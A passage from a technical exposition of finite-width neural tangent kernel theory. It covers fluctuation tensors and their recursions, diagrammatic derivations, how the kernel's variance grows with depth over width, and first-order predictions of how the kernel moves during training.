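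As n grows, Σ tends to K. The average of $W_{ij}W_{kj'}$ is zero unless i = k and j = j′, in which case it is $C_W/n$, so the double sum becomes an average over n neurons. The result is Jacot and colleagues' recursion for the frozen NTK. With one hidden layer, the convergence follows from the law of large numbers, which is how *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) proves it.

For one hidden ReLU layer and one input, the kernel is an average over neurons that we can write out:

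$$\widehat\Theta(x,x)=\frac Kn\sum_{j=1}^n 2\,\mathbf 1[u_j>0]\,\big(u_j^2+v_j^2\big).$$

Here $u_j$ and $v_j$ are independent standard Gaussians for the neuron's preactivation and output weight, respectively. Each term has mean 2 and variance 12. At n = 100 the kernel therefore has mean 2K and standard deviation 0.35K, or 17% of the mean.

### The quantities needed to first order

The first-order statistics include V and S, which describe the outputs, as well as four other tensors, A, B, D and F, and another mean correction. Roberts and Yaida derived recursions for these four tensors. The table gives the solutions for a ReLU network with $C_W=2$ and a single input, in units of K². Dividing an entry by n gives the covariance or variance described.

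| Symbol | What it measures | L hidden layers | L = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| V | Variance of Σ | 5L | 40 |
| D | Covariance of Σ with an output's NTK | 3L(L+1) | 216 |
| F | Covariance of $z_iz_k$ with $\widehat\Theta_{ik}$, for two different outputs | L(L+1) | 72 |
| A | Covariance of the NTKs of two different outputs | L(L+1)(7L+5)/3 | 1,464 |
| B | Variance of $\widehat\Theta_{ik}$ for two different outputs | L(L+1)(2L+1)/3 | 408 |

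The remaining two quantities are S, the shift in the mean output covariance, and $\Theta^{\{1\}}$, the corresponding shift in the mean NTK. Both are zero in this example.

B describes interference between outputs. At infinite width, $\widehat\Theta_{ik}$ is zero when $i \neq k$, so a training signal for one output doesn't change the others. With n = 100 and L = 8, this entry has a standard deviation of 2.0K, compared with a mean of 9K for an output's own kernel. In a digit classifier, a step that corrects one digit's score would typically move another digit's score by about a fifth as much, in a direction that depends on the random weights.

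D and F describe how the kernel correlates with the outputs. At the same depth and width, the correlation between Σ and an output's NTK is about 0.7, so networks with large initial outputs also tend to have large kernels. With squared error, the loss on one example initially falls at the rate $\widehat\Theta\,(f-y)^2$, whose average over networks contains $\mathbb{E}[\widehat\Theta f^2]$. This term is larger than $\mathbb{E}[\widehat\Theta]\,\mathbb{E}[f^2]$ by a fraction (D+2F)/(nKΘ) = 5L/n, or 40% at L = 8 and n = 100.

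### Two diagrams for F

Deriving these recursions by hand takes pages of algebra. Guillen and colleagues replaced most of that algebra with Feynman diagrams, extending the diagrams that *Structures of Neural Network Effective Theories* uses for preactivations. F measures how two preactivations, $z_i(x_1)$ and $z_k(x_2)$, vary together with the kernel entry $\widehat\Theta_{ik}(x_3,x_4)$. It is a good example because only two diagrams contribute to it.

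1. Draw a solid outer line for each preactivation and a pair of dotted outer lines for the kernel entry, one for each of its inputs.
2. Join the outer lines in pairs that belong to the same neuron of layer ℓ+1. Here the solid line for $x_1$ meets the dotted line for $x_3$, and the solid line for $x_2$ meets the dotted line for $x_4$. Each junction contributes a factor $C_W/n$ and sends one inner line down to layer ℓ.
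3. Label the inner lines with the functions they carry, $\sigma_1\sigma'_3$ and $\sigma_2\sigma'_4$, where the subscript gives the input. The slope σ′ comes from differentiating through the neuron.
4. End each inner line on a blob, which stands for a Gaussian average with covariance K. Lines that end on the same blob belong to the same neuron.
5. Sum over the neurons.

If both inner lines end on the same blob, the diagram contains a single sum over n neurons. The two dotted lines also meet there, which contributes the frozen kernel $\Theta_{34}$ of layer ℓ. The diagram is worth

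$$\Big(\frac{C_W}{n}\Big)^2 n\;\mathbb{E}\big[\sigma_1\sigma_2\sigma'_3\sigma'_4\big]\,\Theta_{34}.$$

If the lines end on different blobs, something must connect the two neurons, because otherwise the average would factorize and vanish. At this order the only possible connection is the tensor F of layer ℓ, which contributes F/n. Its solid lines act as derivatives on the functions in the blobs. There are now about n² pairs of neurons, so this diagram is also of order 1/n. Adding the two diagrams and removing the common factor 1/n gives

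$$F^{(\ell+1)}_{1324}=C_W^2\,\mathbb{E}\big[\sigma_1\sigma_2\sigma'_3\sigma'_4\big]\,\Theta^{(\ell)}_{34}+C_W^2\sum_{a,b}\mathbb{E}\big[\partial_a(\sigma_1\sigma'_3)\big]\,\mathbb{E}\big[\partial_b(\sigma_2\sigma'_4)\big]\,F^{(\ell)}_{a3b4}.$$

The recursion for F, like the one for V, adds a term created at each layer to one inherited from the previous layer. For a single input to a ReLU network, the created term is 4 · (K/2) · ℓK = 2ℓK² and the inherited term is multiplied by 1, so F grows to L(L+1)K² after L hidden layers. The created term increases with depth because it contains Θ, which grows by K per layer.

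Guillen and colleagues proved that their rules reproduce all the known first-order recursions for the NTK and for the higher derivatives that enter during training. They also proved that adding tensors with more lines extends the rules to every order in 1/n. Beyond first order, they explicitly checked one such tensor, the analogue of D at order 1/n², and left a full analysis of the higher-order tensors to later work.

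### The shift in the mean

Guillen and colleagues also used the diagrams to derive a recursion for $\Theta^{\{1\}}$ that they had not found in earlier work. Two of its five diagrams carry forward the mean corrections S and $\Theta^{\{1\}}$ from the layer below, and the other three contain V, D and F. The mean kernel therefore shifts partly because the outputs fluctuate and partly because the kernel fluctuates with them.

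They proved that the mean of $\widehat\Theta(x,x)$ has no finite-width correction at any order for ReLU and other scale-invariant activations, which satisfy σ(λz) = λσ(z) for λ > 0. For ReLU, a symmetry argument is enough. Reversing the sign of all the weights into neuron j switches the neuron between active and inactive but leaves $\widehat\Theta_{jj}$ unchanged. The squared slope therefore averages ½ regardless of $\widehat\Theta_{jj}$, and with $C_W=2$ the mean kernel grows by exactly K per layer at every width.

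The argument fails for two different inputs, because the chance that a neuron is active for both depends on the angle between their hidden representations, and this angle varies with the same random weights as the kernel. For two orthogonal inputs of equal length and two hidden layers, expanding in the entries of Σ gives

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\widehat\Theta(x_1,x_2)\big]=\Big(0.686-\frac{0.05}{n}\Big)K .$$

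The correction to the mean is small because two larger contributions nearly cancel. The last layer of weights contributes −0.29/n, the shift already found for the output covariance, and the earlier layers contribute +0.24/n. At n = 100, the mean is less than 0.1% below its infinite-width value, but the standard deviation of the same entry, about $2.2K/\sqrt n$, is 32% of the mean.

This difference in size makes the mean correction hard to measure. At n = 100, it would take about 200,000 sampled networks just to bring the standard error down to the size of the correction. Guillen and colleagues sampled five million ReLU networks with three hidden layers and an output layer. The mean kernel agreed with its infinite-width value at equal inputs, but at distinct inputs it approached that value only as the width grew.

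GeLU, a smooth activation similar to ReLU, is not scale-invariant, and its mean kernel has a correction even when the two inputs are equal. Guillen and colleagues solved the recursions numerically, again for four layers, and compared the solutions with averages over a million networks for the output kernel and 100,000 for the NTK. The corrected means closely matched the sampled ones at widths of about 20 and above. The solutions for A, B, D, F and V also agreed well with the samples.

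The corrected kernel can match the mean NTK at width 20 and still be a poor description of an individual network of that width. To first order, the standard deviation of the NTK in a ReLU network with three hidden layers of width 20 is about 70% of its mean. Guillen and colleagues call the infinite-width result "exact" for scale-invariant activations, but it is exact only for the mean.

### How the spread grows with depth

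The variance of one output's NTK is (A+2B)/n. Dividing by the squared mean, $(L+1)^2K^2$, gives the relative variance for a single ReLU input,

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\widehat\Theta)}{\mathbb{E}[\widehat\Theta]^2}\approx\frac Ln\cdot\frac{11L+7}{3(L+1)},$$

which is close to 11L/(3n) in deep networks. The depth-to-width ratio thus controls the spread of the kernel as well as the shape of the output distribution. Roberts and Yaida found that it also does so for tanh-like activations.

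This is again only the first term of a series. Hanin and Nica (2019), in *Finite Depth and Width Corrections to the Neural Tangent Kernel*, treated depth and width together and proved for ReLU networks that

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[\widehat\Theta(x,x)^2]}{\mathbb{E}[\widehat\Theta(x,x)]^2}\quad\text{is of order}\quad e^{5L/n},$$

up to constant factors that they do not specify. (Their depth counts weight layers, which changes the exponent only slightly.) If depth and width grow in proportion, the NTK therefore stays random even in an infinitely large network. The theorem does not require Gaussian weights, only a symmetric distribution with a density and a finite fourth moment.

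To get a number for a given network, write the kernel as a sum of L+1 contributions, one per layer of weights. Each contribution has mean K and is the squared size of the signal entering that layer times the squared size of the gradient coming back to it. Now average the product of the contributions from weight layers i and j. A hidden layer that lies outside the stretch between them affects both contributions in the same way, either both through the signal or both through the gradient, and supplies a factor 1 + 5/n. A hidden layer between them affects one through the signal and the other through the gradient, which are only weakly related, and supplies about 1 + 1/n. Hence

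$$\mathbb{E}\big[\widehat\Theta^2\big]\approx K^2\sum_{i,j=1}^{L+1}\Big(1+\frac5n\Big)^{L-|i-j|}\Big(1+\frac1n\Big)^{|i-j|}.$$

*Neural Tangent Kernel Beyond the Infinite-Width Limit* (Seleznova and Kutyniok, 2022) derived these factors and showed that the neglected terms are small in wide networks. The table shows the formula's values for the ReLU example with n = 100.

| Hidden layers L | Mean NTK, in units of K | Relative variance, first order | Relative variance, all layers multiplied | Standard deviation / mean |
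|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 17% |
| 2 | 3 | 0.06 | 0.07 | 26% |
| 8 | 9 | 0.28 | 0.32 | 57% |
| 20 | 21 | 0.72 | 1.1 | about 100% |
| 100 | 101 | 3.7 | about 50 | about 700% |

The mean in every row is exactly the infinite-width value, so checking only the mean would show perfect agreement even at 100 layers, where the kernel of an individual network is almost unpredictable.

The spread affects the choice of learning rate. If the kernel stays fixed during training, a gradient step of size η on one example multiplies the error by $1-\eta\widehat\Theta$, so training diverges if $\widehat\Theta$ exceeds 2/η. At infinite width, setting η to one over the mean kernel would remove the error in a single step. At L = 8 and n = 100, if $\widehat\Theta$ is roughly log-normal, about 6% of networks have a kernel more than twice the mean, and training them with this η would diverge.

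Many analyses assume that signals and gradients are independent, which would replace the factor 1 + 1/n by 1. Seleznova and Kutyniok warn against doing so when depth is comparable to width. To first order, the assumption would lower the coefficient of L/n in deep networks from 11/3 to 10/3, a modest error.

In the limit of large depth and width with a fixed ratio λ = L/n, the double sum becomes

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[\widehat\Theta^2]}{\mathbb{E}[\widehat\Theta]^2}\to\frac{e^{5\lambda}}{2\lambda}\Big(1-\frac{1-e^{-4\lambda}}{4\lambda}\Big).$$

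At λ = 1 this is 56, compared with $e^5\approx148$. Hanin and Nica's unspecified constants allow for this difference, but the factor 1/(2λ) keeps shrinking as λ grows, so the two results cannot both hold for arbitrarily large λ. The extra factor comes from the sum over pairs of layers. In very deep networks, only contributions from nearby layers fluctuate together strongly, and such pairs are a small share of all pairs.

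Seleznova and Kutyniok compared their formulas with samples of 500 networks at widths of 100, 200 and 500 and found good agreement. For two different inputs they could prove only a loose bound on the spread, but in their samples the spread was slightly larger than for equal inputs. The orthogonal inputs fit this pattern, with a spread of 32% at two hidden layers, against 26% for equal inputs. In their earlier paper, *Analyzing Finite Neural Networks* (2020), they sampled 200 networks per setting and concluded that, near critical initialization, NTK theory can describe average behaviour while random effects may still be significant. Samples of a few hundred networks are adequate at small L/n but tend to underestimate the variance at large L/n, because most of it then comes from rare networks with very large kernels.

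Lowering the weight variance reduces the kernel's relative variance only if the network has trainable biases. Seleznova and Kutyniok proved that for such networks with $C_W<2$, the relative variance goes to zero in the joint limit, even at a fixed L/n. Below this critical value, the contributions of the weights shrink exponentially with depth, while the biases of the last few layers continue to contribute a nearly constant amount. The kernel becomes predictable because it hardly depends on the earlier layers. Without biases, changing $C_W$ multiplies every contribution by the same factor, so the relative variance stays the same.

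### Criticality for the kernel

At critical initialization, the tensors in the ReLU example grow as powers of the depth L, with D and F growing as L² and A and B as L³. Guillen and colleagues proved more generally that if the Gaussian process kernel is critical, no cumulant involving the NTK grows or shrinks exponentially with depth, at any order in 1/n. The proof uses the fact that an inherited tensor is always multiplied by the same few factors, which the critical conditions $C_W\mathbb{E}[\sigma'\sigma']=1$ and $C_W\mathbb{E}[\sigma\sigma'']=0$ set to 1.

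For ReLU these conditions hold exactly only when the inputs coincide. For two inputs at angle θ, $C_W\mathbb{E}[\sigma'\sigma']$ is 1 − θ/π. In deep layers θ shrinks as 1/ℓ, so the product of these factors over many layers falls as a power of depth. The conclusion therefore still holds for this factor.

In simulations with hidden layers of width 200, the mean NTK grew linearly over 30 layers at $C_W=2$ and grew or shrank exponentially at other values. Critical initialization therefore keeps the kernel's statistics from exploding, but the relative variance is still proportional to L/n, because the variance grows as L³/n and the squared mean grows as L².

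### What the calculation costs

With several inputs, the created terms in A, B, D and F are averages over up to four correlated Gaussian variables. For a general activation, these averages are integrals in up to four dimensions, with one for every combination of four inputs in every layer. Guillen and colleagues found that a direct implementation took too much computation, so they reduced most of the integrals to lower dimensions, dropped derivatives that vanish, and used symmetries to avoid repeated work. Their code accepts any activation function but covers only fully connected networks.

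The recursions also depend on one another. The mean correction $\Theta^{\{1\}}$ depends on D, F, V and S, and the variance of the kernel depends on A and B as well. For 128 inputs, A, B, D, F and V have about 340 million independent entries per layer in total, ten times as many as V alone.

ReLU needs extra care because the formula for $\Theta^{\{1\}}$ differentiates the slope σ′, which is a step function, up to four times. One can avoid differentiating the step function by taking the Gaussian average first, which gives (π − θ)/(2π), and then differentiating with respect to the entries of Σ. For nearly parallel inputs, the resulting terms grow as fast as 1/sin³θ and largely cancel, so rounding errors can be larger than the result.

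For a single trained network, computing $\widehat\Theta$ directly from the gradients at initialization usually takes less work than using the recursions, and the result includes that network's deviation from the mean. The recursions are more useful for predicting averages over many networks, or how the spread depends on width and depth, before building any. To check them, one can compute $\widehat\Theta(x,x)$ in a few hundred random networks and multiply its sample variance by n. The result should be close to 12K² for one hidden ReLU layer, and about 58K² for two, plus a correction of relative order 1/n.

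## Predicting how the kernel moves during training

At finite width n, training changes the NTK along with the output. Two more tensors, both computable at initialization, determine to first order in 1/n how far the kernel moves and how this affects the output.

### A chain of equations

Write $r_a(t)=f(x_a;t)-y_a$ for the remaining error on training example a. Under gradient flow with squared error, any function A of the parameters changes at the rate

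$$\frac{dA}{dt}=-\sum_a r_a\sum_\mu\partial_\mu A\;\partial_\mu f(x_a).$$

If A is the output, the inner sum is the NTK. If A is the NTK, the inner sum is a tensor with three inputs,

$$O_3(x_1,x_2,x_3)=\sum_\mu\partial_\mu\widehat\Theta(x_1,x_2)\;\partial_\mu f(x_3),$$

which measures how much a parameter step that changes the output at $x_3$ also changes the kernel between $x_1$ and $x_2$. Applying the same step to $O_3$ gives $O_4$, and so on:

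$$\frac{df}{dt}=-\sum_a\widehat\Theta\,r_a,\qquad\frac{d\widehat\Theta}{dt}=-\sum_aO_3\,r_a,\qquad\frac{dO_3}{dt}=-\sum_aO_4\,r_a,\qquad\dots$$

In each equation, the last input of the tensor on the right is $x_a$. Dyer and Gur-Ari derived this chain, and Huang and Yau (2019) independently found it in *Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks and Neural Tangent Hierarchy*, where they call it the neural tangent hierarchy. For smooth activations, the chain is exact at every width, but it never closes because each equation contains the next tensor.

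Written out, $O_3$ contains second derivatives of the output:

$$O_3(x_1,x_2,x_3)=\sum_{\mu,\nu}\big[\partial_{\mu\nu}f_1\,\partial_\mu f_2\,\partial_\nu f_3+\partial_\mu f_1\,\partial_{\mu\nu}f_2\,\partial_\nu f_3\big].$$

It is therefore zero for any model that is linear in its parameters, and the kernel of such a model never moves.

### How far the kernel moves

At the start of training, the mean kernel changes at the rate $-\sum_a\mathbb E[O_3\,(f_a-y_a)]$. The term containing the targets $y_a$ vanishes because $O_3$ is a product of an odd number of derivative tensors (three) and so has zero mean. In the remaining term, $O_3$ forms a cluster of three points and the output $f_a$ forms a cluster of one, so the counting rule gives a rate of order 1/n. Each further time derivative adds an error factor and attaches another gradient, and neither can raise the exponent of n. All time derivatives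 of the mean kernel at t = 0 are therefore at most of order 1/n, and so is the mean change after any fixed training time, if the Taylor series in t is valid.

A single network's kernel also moves by about 1/n. The small mean is not enough to show this, because large changes of opposite sign could cancel in the average. But the square of $O_3$ has two clusters of three points, so its mean is of order 1/n², and $O_3$ is typically of order 1/n.

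The kernel's movement during training scales as $n^{-1}$ with width $n$, so it is much smaller than the $n^{-1/2}$ spread of the kernel between random initializations. Doubling the width halves the movement but reduces the spread by only about 30%.

Jacot and colleagues' earlier analysis gave a weaker bound of $n^{-1/2}$ on the movement. The linear network with one hidden layer and input 1, $f=n^{-1/2}\sum_iV_iU_i$, shows how a factor of $\sqrt n$ can get lost. Its matrix of second derivatives has eigenvalues $\pm n^{-1/2}$, and its gradient has squared length $\widehat\Theta=(|U|^2+|V|^2)/n$, which is about 2. Multiplying these sizes bounds $O_3$ by about $4/\sqrt n$. The exact value is

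$$O_3=\frac{4f}{n},$$

which is smaller by a factor of about $\sqrt n$ because the products $V_iU_i$ have random signs and mostly cancel. The larger bound is attained when U and V are equal, which practically never happens at random initialization.

### The first-order correction

$O_5$ has a cluster of five points, so it is of order 1/n² in a typical network. Over a fixed training time, $O_4$ therefore changes by about 1/n², and to first order in 1/n one can keep it at its initial value. $O_4$ itself is of order 1/n, so one can't drop it. In linear networks, the part of $O_4$ with a third derivative is smaller than order 1/n, but the part with two second derivatives is still of order 1/n.

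With $O_4$ constant, one can integrate the chain upwards. The errors inside the integrals need only their leading-order values, $r(t)=e^{-t\widehat\Theta_0}r(0)$, where $\widehat\Theta_0$ is the network's own initial kernel on the training set. Dyer and Gur-Ari obtain $\widehat\Theta(t)=\widehat\Theta_0+\widehat\Theta_1(t)$, up to terms of order 1/n², with

$$\widehat\Theta_1(x_1,x_2;t)=-\sum_aO_3(x_1,x_2,x_a)\int_0^t\!r_a(t')\,dt'+\sum_{a,b}O_4(x_1,x_2,x_a,x_b)\int_0^t\!r_a(t')\int_0^{t'}\!r_b(t'')\,dt''\,dt'.$$

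The first term is the kernel's initial response to the training errors, added up over time. Its sign varies randomly from network to network. The second term appears because training also changes that response. It is quadratic in the errors, so it matters more when the targets are far from the initial outputs.

Putting the moving kernel back into the equation for the output gives, on the training set,

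$$f(t)=y+e^{-t\widehat\Theta_0}\Big[1-\int_0^te^{t'\widehat\Theta_0}\,\widehat\Theta_1(t')\,e^{-t'\widehat\Theta_0}\,dt'\Big]\big(f(0)-y\big).$$

The 1 in the bracket gives the usual exponential decay. In the integral, the initial error decays under the starting kernel until time t′, the kernel's change then acts on it once, and the result decays under the starting kernel for the remaining time.

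The kernel stops moving as the errors vanish, so the last part of training is again exponential decay, governed by the fixed kernel $\widehat\Theta_0+\widehat\Theta_1(\infty)$. The time integral of an error component is its initial size divided by its eigenvalue, so the slowly learned components move the kernel most. If an eigenvalue of $\widehat\Theta_0$ is close to zero, the late-time correction can be large even in a wide network.

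For a particular network, one can compute the $O_3$ term without building the tensor. The sum $\sum_aO_3(x_1,x_2,x_a)v_a$ is the derivative of $\widehat\Theta(x_1,x_2)$ along the parameter direction $\sum_av_a\nabla f(x_a)$. One can estimate it by moving the parameters slightly in that direction, recomputing the kernel and dividing the change by the step size. Differentiating the sum along a second such direction gives the $O_4$ term. The full tensor soon becomes too large to store, since $O_4$ has 160,000 entries for 20 training inputs and 1.6 × 10¹³ for 2,000, before allowing for symmetry.

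### One training example

With a single training example all the matrices are numbers, and the integrals are easy. Let $\lambda=\widehat\Theta_0$, and let $s=1-e^{-\lambda t}$ be the fraction of the initial error removed by time t. Then

$$\widehat\Theta_1(t)=-\frac{O_3\,r(0)}{\lambda}\,s+\frac{O_4\,r(0)^2}{2\lambda^2}\,s^2 .$$

For the linear network with one hidden layer, $O_3=4f/n$, and differentiating once more gives $O_4=4\widehat\Theta/n$. At the end of training s = 1, and the two terms combine to

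$$\widehat\Theta_1(\infty)=\frac{2\,\big(y^2-f(0)^2\big)}{n\lambda}.$$

The kernel grows if the target is larger in magnitude than the initial output, and shrinks if the target is smaller. In this network the kernel measures the total squared size of the weights, and the weights must grow to produce a larger output.

This case also has an exact solution. The chain closes, with $d\widehat\Theta/dt=-4fr/n$ and $df/dt=-\widehat\Theta r$, so $\widehat\Theta^2-4f^2/n$ stays constant during training. The final kernel is therefore

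$$\widehat\Theta(\infty)=\sqrt{\lambda^2+\frac{4\,(y^2-f(0)^2)}{n}} .$$

The table compares the two results for a network that starts with f = 0 and λ = 2.

| Width n | Target y | Kernel change, first order | Kernel change, exact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| 100 | 3 | 0.090 | 0.088 |
| 100 | 10 | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| 10 | 3 | 0.90 | 0.76 |

The accuracy depends on y²/n, so the width n must be large relative to the squared target y². Initial outputs have unit variance here, so a target of 10 is ten standard deviations from their mean.

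For n = 100 and a target of y = 3, the output predicted with a growing kernel exceeds the fixed-kernel prediction by at most 0.014, about 0.5% of the target. Both predictions end at y = 3 because training removes the error. At a typical target of y = 1, the kernel's change by the end of training has a standard deviation across networks of about 0.014, compared with 0.2 for the initial kernel.

### Tests on handwritten digits

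Dyer and Gur-Ari tested the scaling and the formulas on two classes of MNIST digits. To test the scaling, they trained networks of various widths with several activation functions for 1,024 steps at learning rate 1.0 on 1,000 images per class. They followed one randomly chosen entry of the kernel and averaged its change over 100 initializations. A 1/n fit matched the measurements well.

The second test was more demanding because it compared predictions with individual training runs. The networks trained on 10 images per class at learning rate 0.1, and the first-order predictions covered one kernel entry and the output on one image. In wide networks, the predicted curves stayed very close to the actual ones throughout training, and the agreement was still reasonable at modest widths. All the networks classified their training images perfectly by the end.

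These runs confirm that the two tensors at initialization contain most of the information needed to predict the kernel's path. However, they are single runs on 20 images, compared by eye, and they do not show how the accuracy changes with the size of the training set. Dyer and Gur-Ari used only smooth activations for the trajectories because they doubted that their assumptions held for ReLU.

One can run a similar check on any small network by training it at four or five widths, from many initializations at each width, with the data and total training time fixed. A power of n fitted to the average magnitude of the kernel's change should have an exponent near −1. An exponent near −½ may mean that the change was measured from the frozen NTK instead of from each network's own initial kernel.

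### Assumptions and proofs

The argument that the kernel moves by order 1/n assumes that the training time and training set stay fixed as n grows. It also relies on the counting rule, which is a conjecture for most activations, and assumes that the kernel is an analytic function of time and that the Taylor series and the large-width limit can be exchanged. The explicit formulas further assume squared error. For linear networks, Dyer and Gur-Ari showed that the kernel's change after a fixed number of stochastic gradient steps has a mean of order 1/n and a variance of order 1/n². Aitken and Gur-Ari proved the counting rule for polynomial activations, but the exchange of limits remains an assumption there.

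Huang and Yau avoid both the counting rule and the exchange of limits. They consider gradient flow with squared error in networks of any fixed depth without biases, with smooth activations such as tanh whose derivatives are bounded. They prove that, with high probability over the initialization,

$$\Big|\frac{d\widehat\Theta}{dt}\Big|\le\text{constant}\times\frac{(1+t)\,(\log n)^{c}}{n}.$$

The proof writes every tensor in the chain as a power of the width n times a product of averages over neurons. These averages concentrate around constants at initialization, and an inequality for the largest vector entry shows that they don't grow too large during training. The bound holds until a time that grows as a power of n slightly below ½.

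They also prove that cutting the chain by holding $O_4$ constant causes an error of order 1/n² in the training outputs at a fixed time, the same order that the counting rule gives. The theorem requires any nine training inputs to be linearly independent, and it holds up to a time that depends on the smallest eigenvalue of the initial kernel.

Proofs that follow training to zero loss require much larger widths. For N training examples, Huang and Yau's proof requires the width n to be at least of order N³, while an earlier proof required N⁴. Ignoring constants and the dependence on the smallest eigenvalue, N³ is 8,000 for 20 images and 8 billion for 2,000 images. The digit experiments suggest that this condition is far stricter than necessary. The theorem holds with high probability rather than on average, so very rare networks could still contribute a lot to the mean.

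None of these results covers ReLU, and a case with one training example shows why. If no neuron crosses its kink in a network with one hidden ReLU layer, n = 100, K = 1, f(0) = 0 and y = 1, then $O_3$ and $O_4$ are twice as large as in the linear network, and the kernel grows by 0.02.

But training moves the preactivation of each active neuron by its output weight times about $1/\sqrt{2n}$, which is 0.07 at n = 100. About 1% of the neurons become inactive because their preactivations start close to zero and their output weights have the sign that pushes them below it. An inactive neuron gets no gradient from this example, so it cannot recover. The number of lost neurons grows as $\sqrt n$ and each contributes about 1/n to the kernel, so losing them reduces the kernel by an amount of order $n^{-1/2}$. At n = 100 this reduction averages 0.045, more than twice the predicted growth, so the kernel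 shrinks instead of growing.

Lee and colleagues nevertheless measured a kernel change of roughly 1/n in ReLU networks trained on 128 images. With many images, a neuron that is inactive for one image can still receive gradients from the others. Neurons then switch on as well as off, and much of the effect cancels, which may explain the difference.

### To the end of training

Roberts and Yaida carry the first-order calculation through to a fully trained network, with finite steps instead of gradient flow. They split $O_3$ into two copies of a simpler tensor, the differential of the NTK (dNTK):

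$$d\widehat\Theta(x_0;x_1,x_2)=\sum_{\mu,\nu}\partial_{\mu\nu}f(x_0)\,\partial_\mu f(x_1)\,\partial_\nu f(x_2),\qquad O_3(x_1,x_2,x_3)=d\widehat\Theta(x_1;x_2,x_3)+d\widehat\Theta(x_2;x_1,x_3).$$

$O_4$ splits in the same way into two second differentials, the ddNTKs. One contains a third derivative and three gradients, and the other two second derivatives and two gradients.

With a finite learning rate η, the output's change in one step includes terms that gradient flow lacks. The η² term contains the dNTK and the η³ term contains a ddNTK, both of order 1/n. The η⁴ term is of order 1/n², so the same few tensors are enough at first order in 1/n.

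The statistics of the dNTK and ddNTKs follow layer-by-layer recursions, as for V and the NTK. The dNTK is zero in the first layer, where preactivations are linear in the weights. In later layers, two tensors, P and Q, describe how the dNTK correlates with the preactivations. For one output and one training input, the mean kernel starts to change at the rate −2(P+2Q)/n. In the linear network with one hidden layer, P is 0 and Q is 1, so the rate is −4/n, which agrees with $O_3=4f/n$. The ddNTKs need four more tensors, and the diagrams of Guillen and colleagues cover all six tensors.

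At infinite width, the fully trained network does not depend on the optimization algorithm, but Roberts and Yaida show that it does at first order. They solve two cases: many steps of ordinary gradient descent, and one large step that would finish training at infinite width, followed by a small correction. The two trained functions have a part in common but differ in algorithm-dependent terms. As in the other derivations, they have to exclude ReLU, and they suggest smooth alternatives such as GELU. They checked their formulas numerically but chose not to publish the plots.

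### A nearly-kernel model of feature learning

To isolate how features change, Roberts and Yaida study a model that is quadratic in its parameters:

$$f(x;\theta)=\sum_\mu\theta_\mu\,\phi_\mu(x)+\frac12\sum_{\mu,\nu}\theta_\mu\theta_\nu\,\psi_{\mu\nu}(x).$$

When ψ = 0, this is a linear model with fixed features φ, and training it amounts to kernel regression. When ψ is small but nonzero, the effective features $\phi_\mu+\sum_\nu\psi_{\mu\nu}\theta_\nu$ change with θ. In a neural network, φ corresponds to the gradient of the output at initialization and ψ to the matrix of second derivatives.

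Let k be the kernel built from φ, and let $d\widehat\Theta$ be the model's version of the dNTK. Starting from θ = 0, the kernel after training is

$$k_{\text{end}}(x_1,x_2)=k(x_1,x_2)+\sum_{a,b}O_3(x_1,x_2,x_a)\,(k^{-1})_{ab}\,y_b .$$

The correction is the $O_3$ term of Dyer and Gur-Ari's late-time kernel for a network with zero initial output. Feature learning here means that the similarity between two inputs comes to depend on the training targets. A model with several outputs develops a different kernel for each output.

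The prediction for a new input still has the form of kernel regression. The kernel is now the average of k and $k_{\text{end}}$, so the prediction also contains products of pairs of targets. Roberts and Yaida call this a nearly-kernel method.

The average has a simple explanation for gradient flow on a single training example x. For each unit of error removed at x, the output at a new input x* changes by the current ratio $\widehat\Theta(x^*,x)/\widehat\Theta(x,x)$. The final prediction therefore depends on this ratio averaged over the error removed. To first order in the quadratic model, the kernel changes in proportion to the error removed, so its average is halfway between its initial and final values.

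With several examples, the formula again depends on how one minimizes the loss. Roberts and Yaida derive the averaged kernel by minimizing the loss directly and give a separate formula for gradient descent.

To describe a finite network, this model must also include a cubic term in θ and let the targets for one output affect the predictions for the others, as they do in the Bayesian posterior. The effects of the cubic term and of ψ², which appear as the two ddNTKs, are of the same order as the effect of the dNTK rather than higher order, because the ddNTKs involve sums over many parameters.

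### How depth changes the movement

In a critically initialized deep network, the small parameter in these models is L/n. Linear networks show how this ratio arises. The second derivative is nonzero only for weights in two different layers, and the contribution from layers i and j is proportional to the distance between them. For one input and K = 1, adding up the pairs gives

$$\mathbb E[O_3f]=\frac2n\sum_{i,j=1}^{L+1}|i-j|=\frac{2L(L+1)(L+2)}{3n}.$$

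The kernel is about L+1, and the error falls by a factor of e in a time 1/(L+1). At its initial rate, the mean kernel would shrink in that time by a fraction

$$\frac{2L(L+2)}{3(L+1)\,n},$$

which is close to 2L/(3n) in deep networks. At n = 100 this is 1% for one hidden layer, 6% for eight and 14% for twenty. Later in training the $O_4$ term can reverse the direction, as it does for large targets in the one-layer example.

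With eight hidden layers, the initial kernel's standard deviation across random linear networks is about 32% of its mean, while training moves the kernel by only 6%. The movement grows in proportion to L/n and the spread grows as the square root of L/n, so the movement catches up with the spread as depth increases. But the two become comparable only when L/n is of order 1, where the first-order theory no longer applies. Roberts and Yaida describe this as a tradeoff between stronger feature learning and larger fluctuations.

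None of these calculations shows that the kernel's movement improves predictions on new data. Huang and Yau cite an experiment in which convolutional networks outperformed their infinite-width kernels by 5 to 6 percentage points. They consider the kernel's movement the likely cause, but did not test this. One could test it by training each finite network alongside a copy with its kernel fixed at the initial value, and comparing the difference in test error with the first-order prediction.

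## When to expand around a different limit

Finite-width corrections around the frozen NTK work only if training changes the kernel very little. Even in a wide network of moderate depth, the kernel can change too much if the output is scaled so that hidden neurons move a lot at any width, or if the number of training examples is close to the width. The corrections then have to start from a different infinite-width limit.

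### The scale of the output

Take a network with one hidden layer and a single number x as input, and divide its output by an extra constant g:

$$F(x)=\frac{1}{g\sqrt n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}V_i\,\sigma(U_ix).$$

This divides every gradient by g and the NTK by g². Multiplying the learning rate by g² compensates, so the output starts to learn at the same speed for every g. The hidden preactivations do not, because under gradient flow

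$$\frac{d(U_ix)}{dt}=-\frac{g}{\sqrt n}\,V_i\,x\sum_a\sigma'(U_ix_a)\,x_a\,r_a .$$

Under NTK scaling ($g = 1$), each preactivation moves by about $1/\sqrt n$. The kernel moves by only $1/n$ because these movements mostly cancel. Under mean-field scaling ($g=\gamma\sqrt n$), each preactivation moves by an amount proportional to $\gamma$ at any width. The constant $\gamma$ sets the strength of feature learning.

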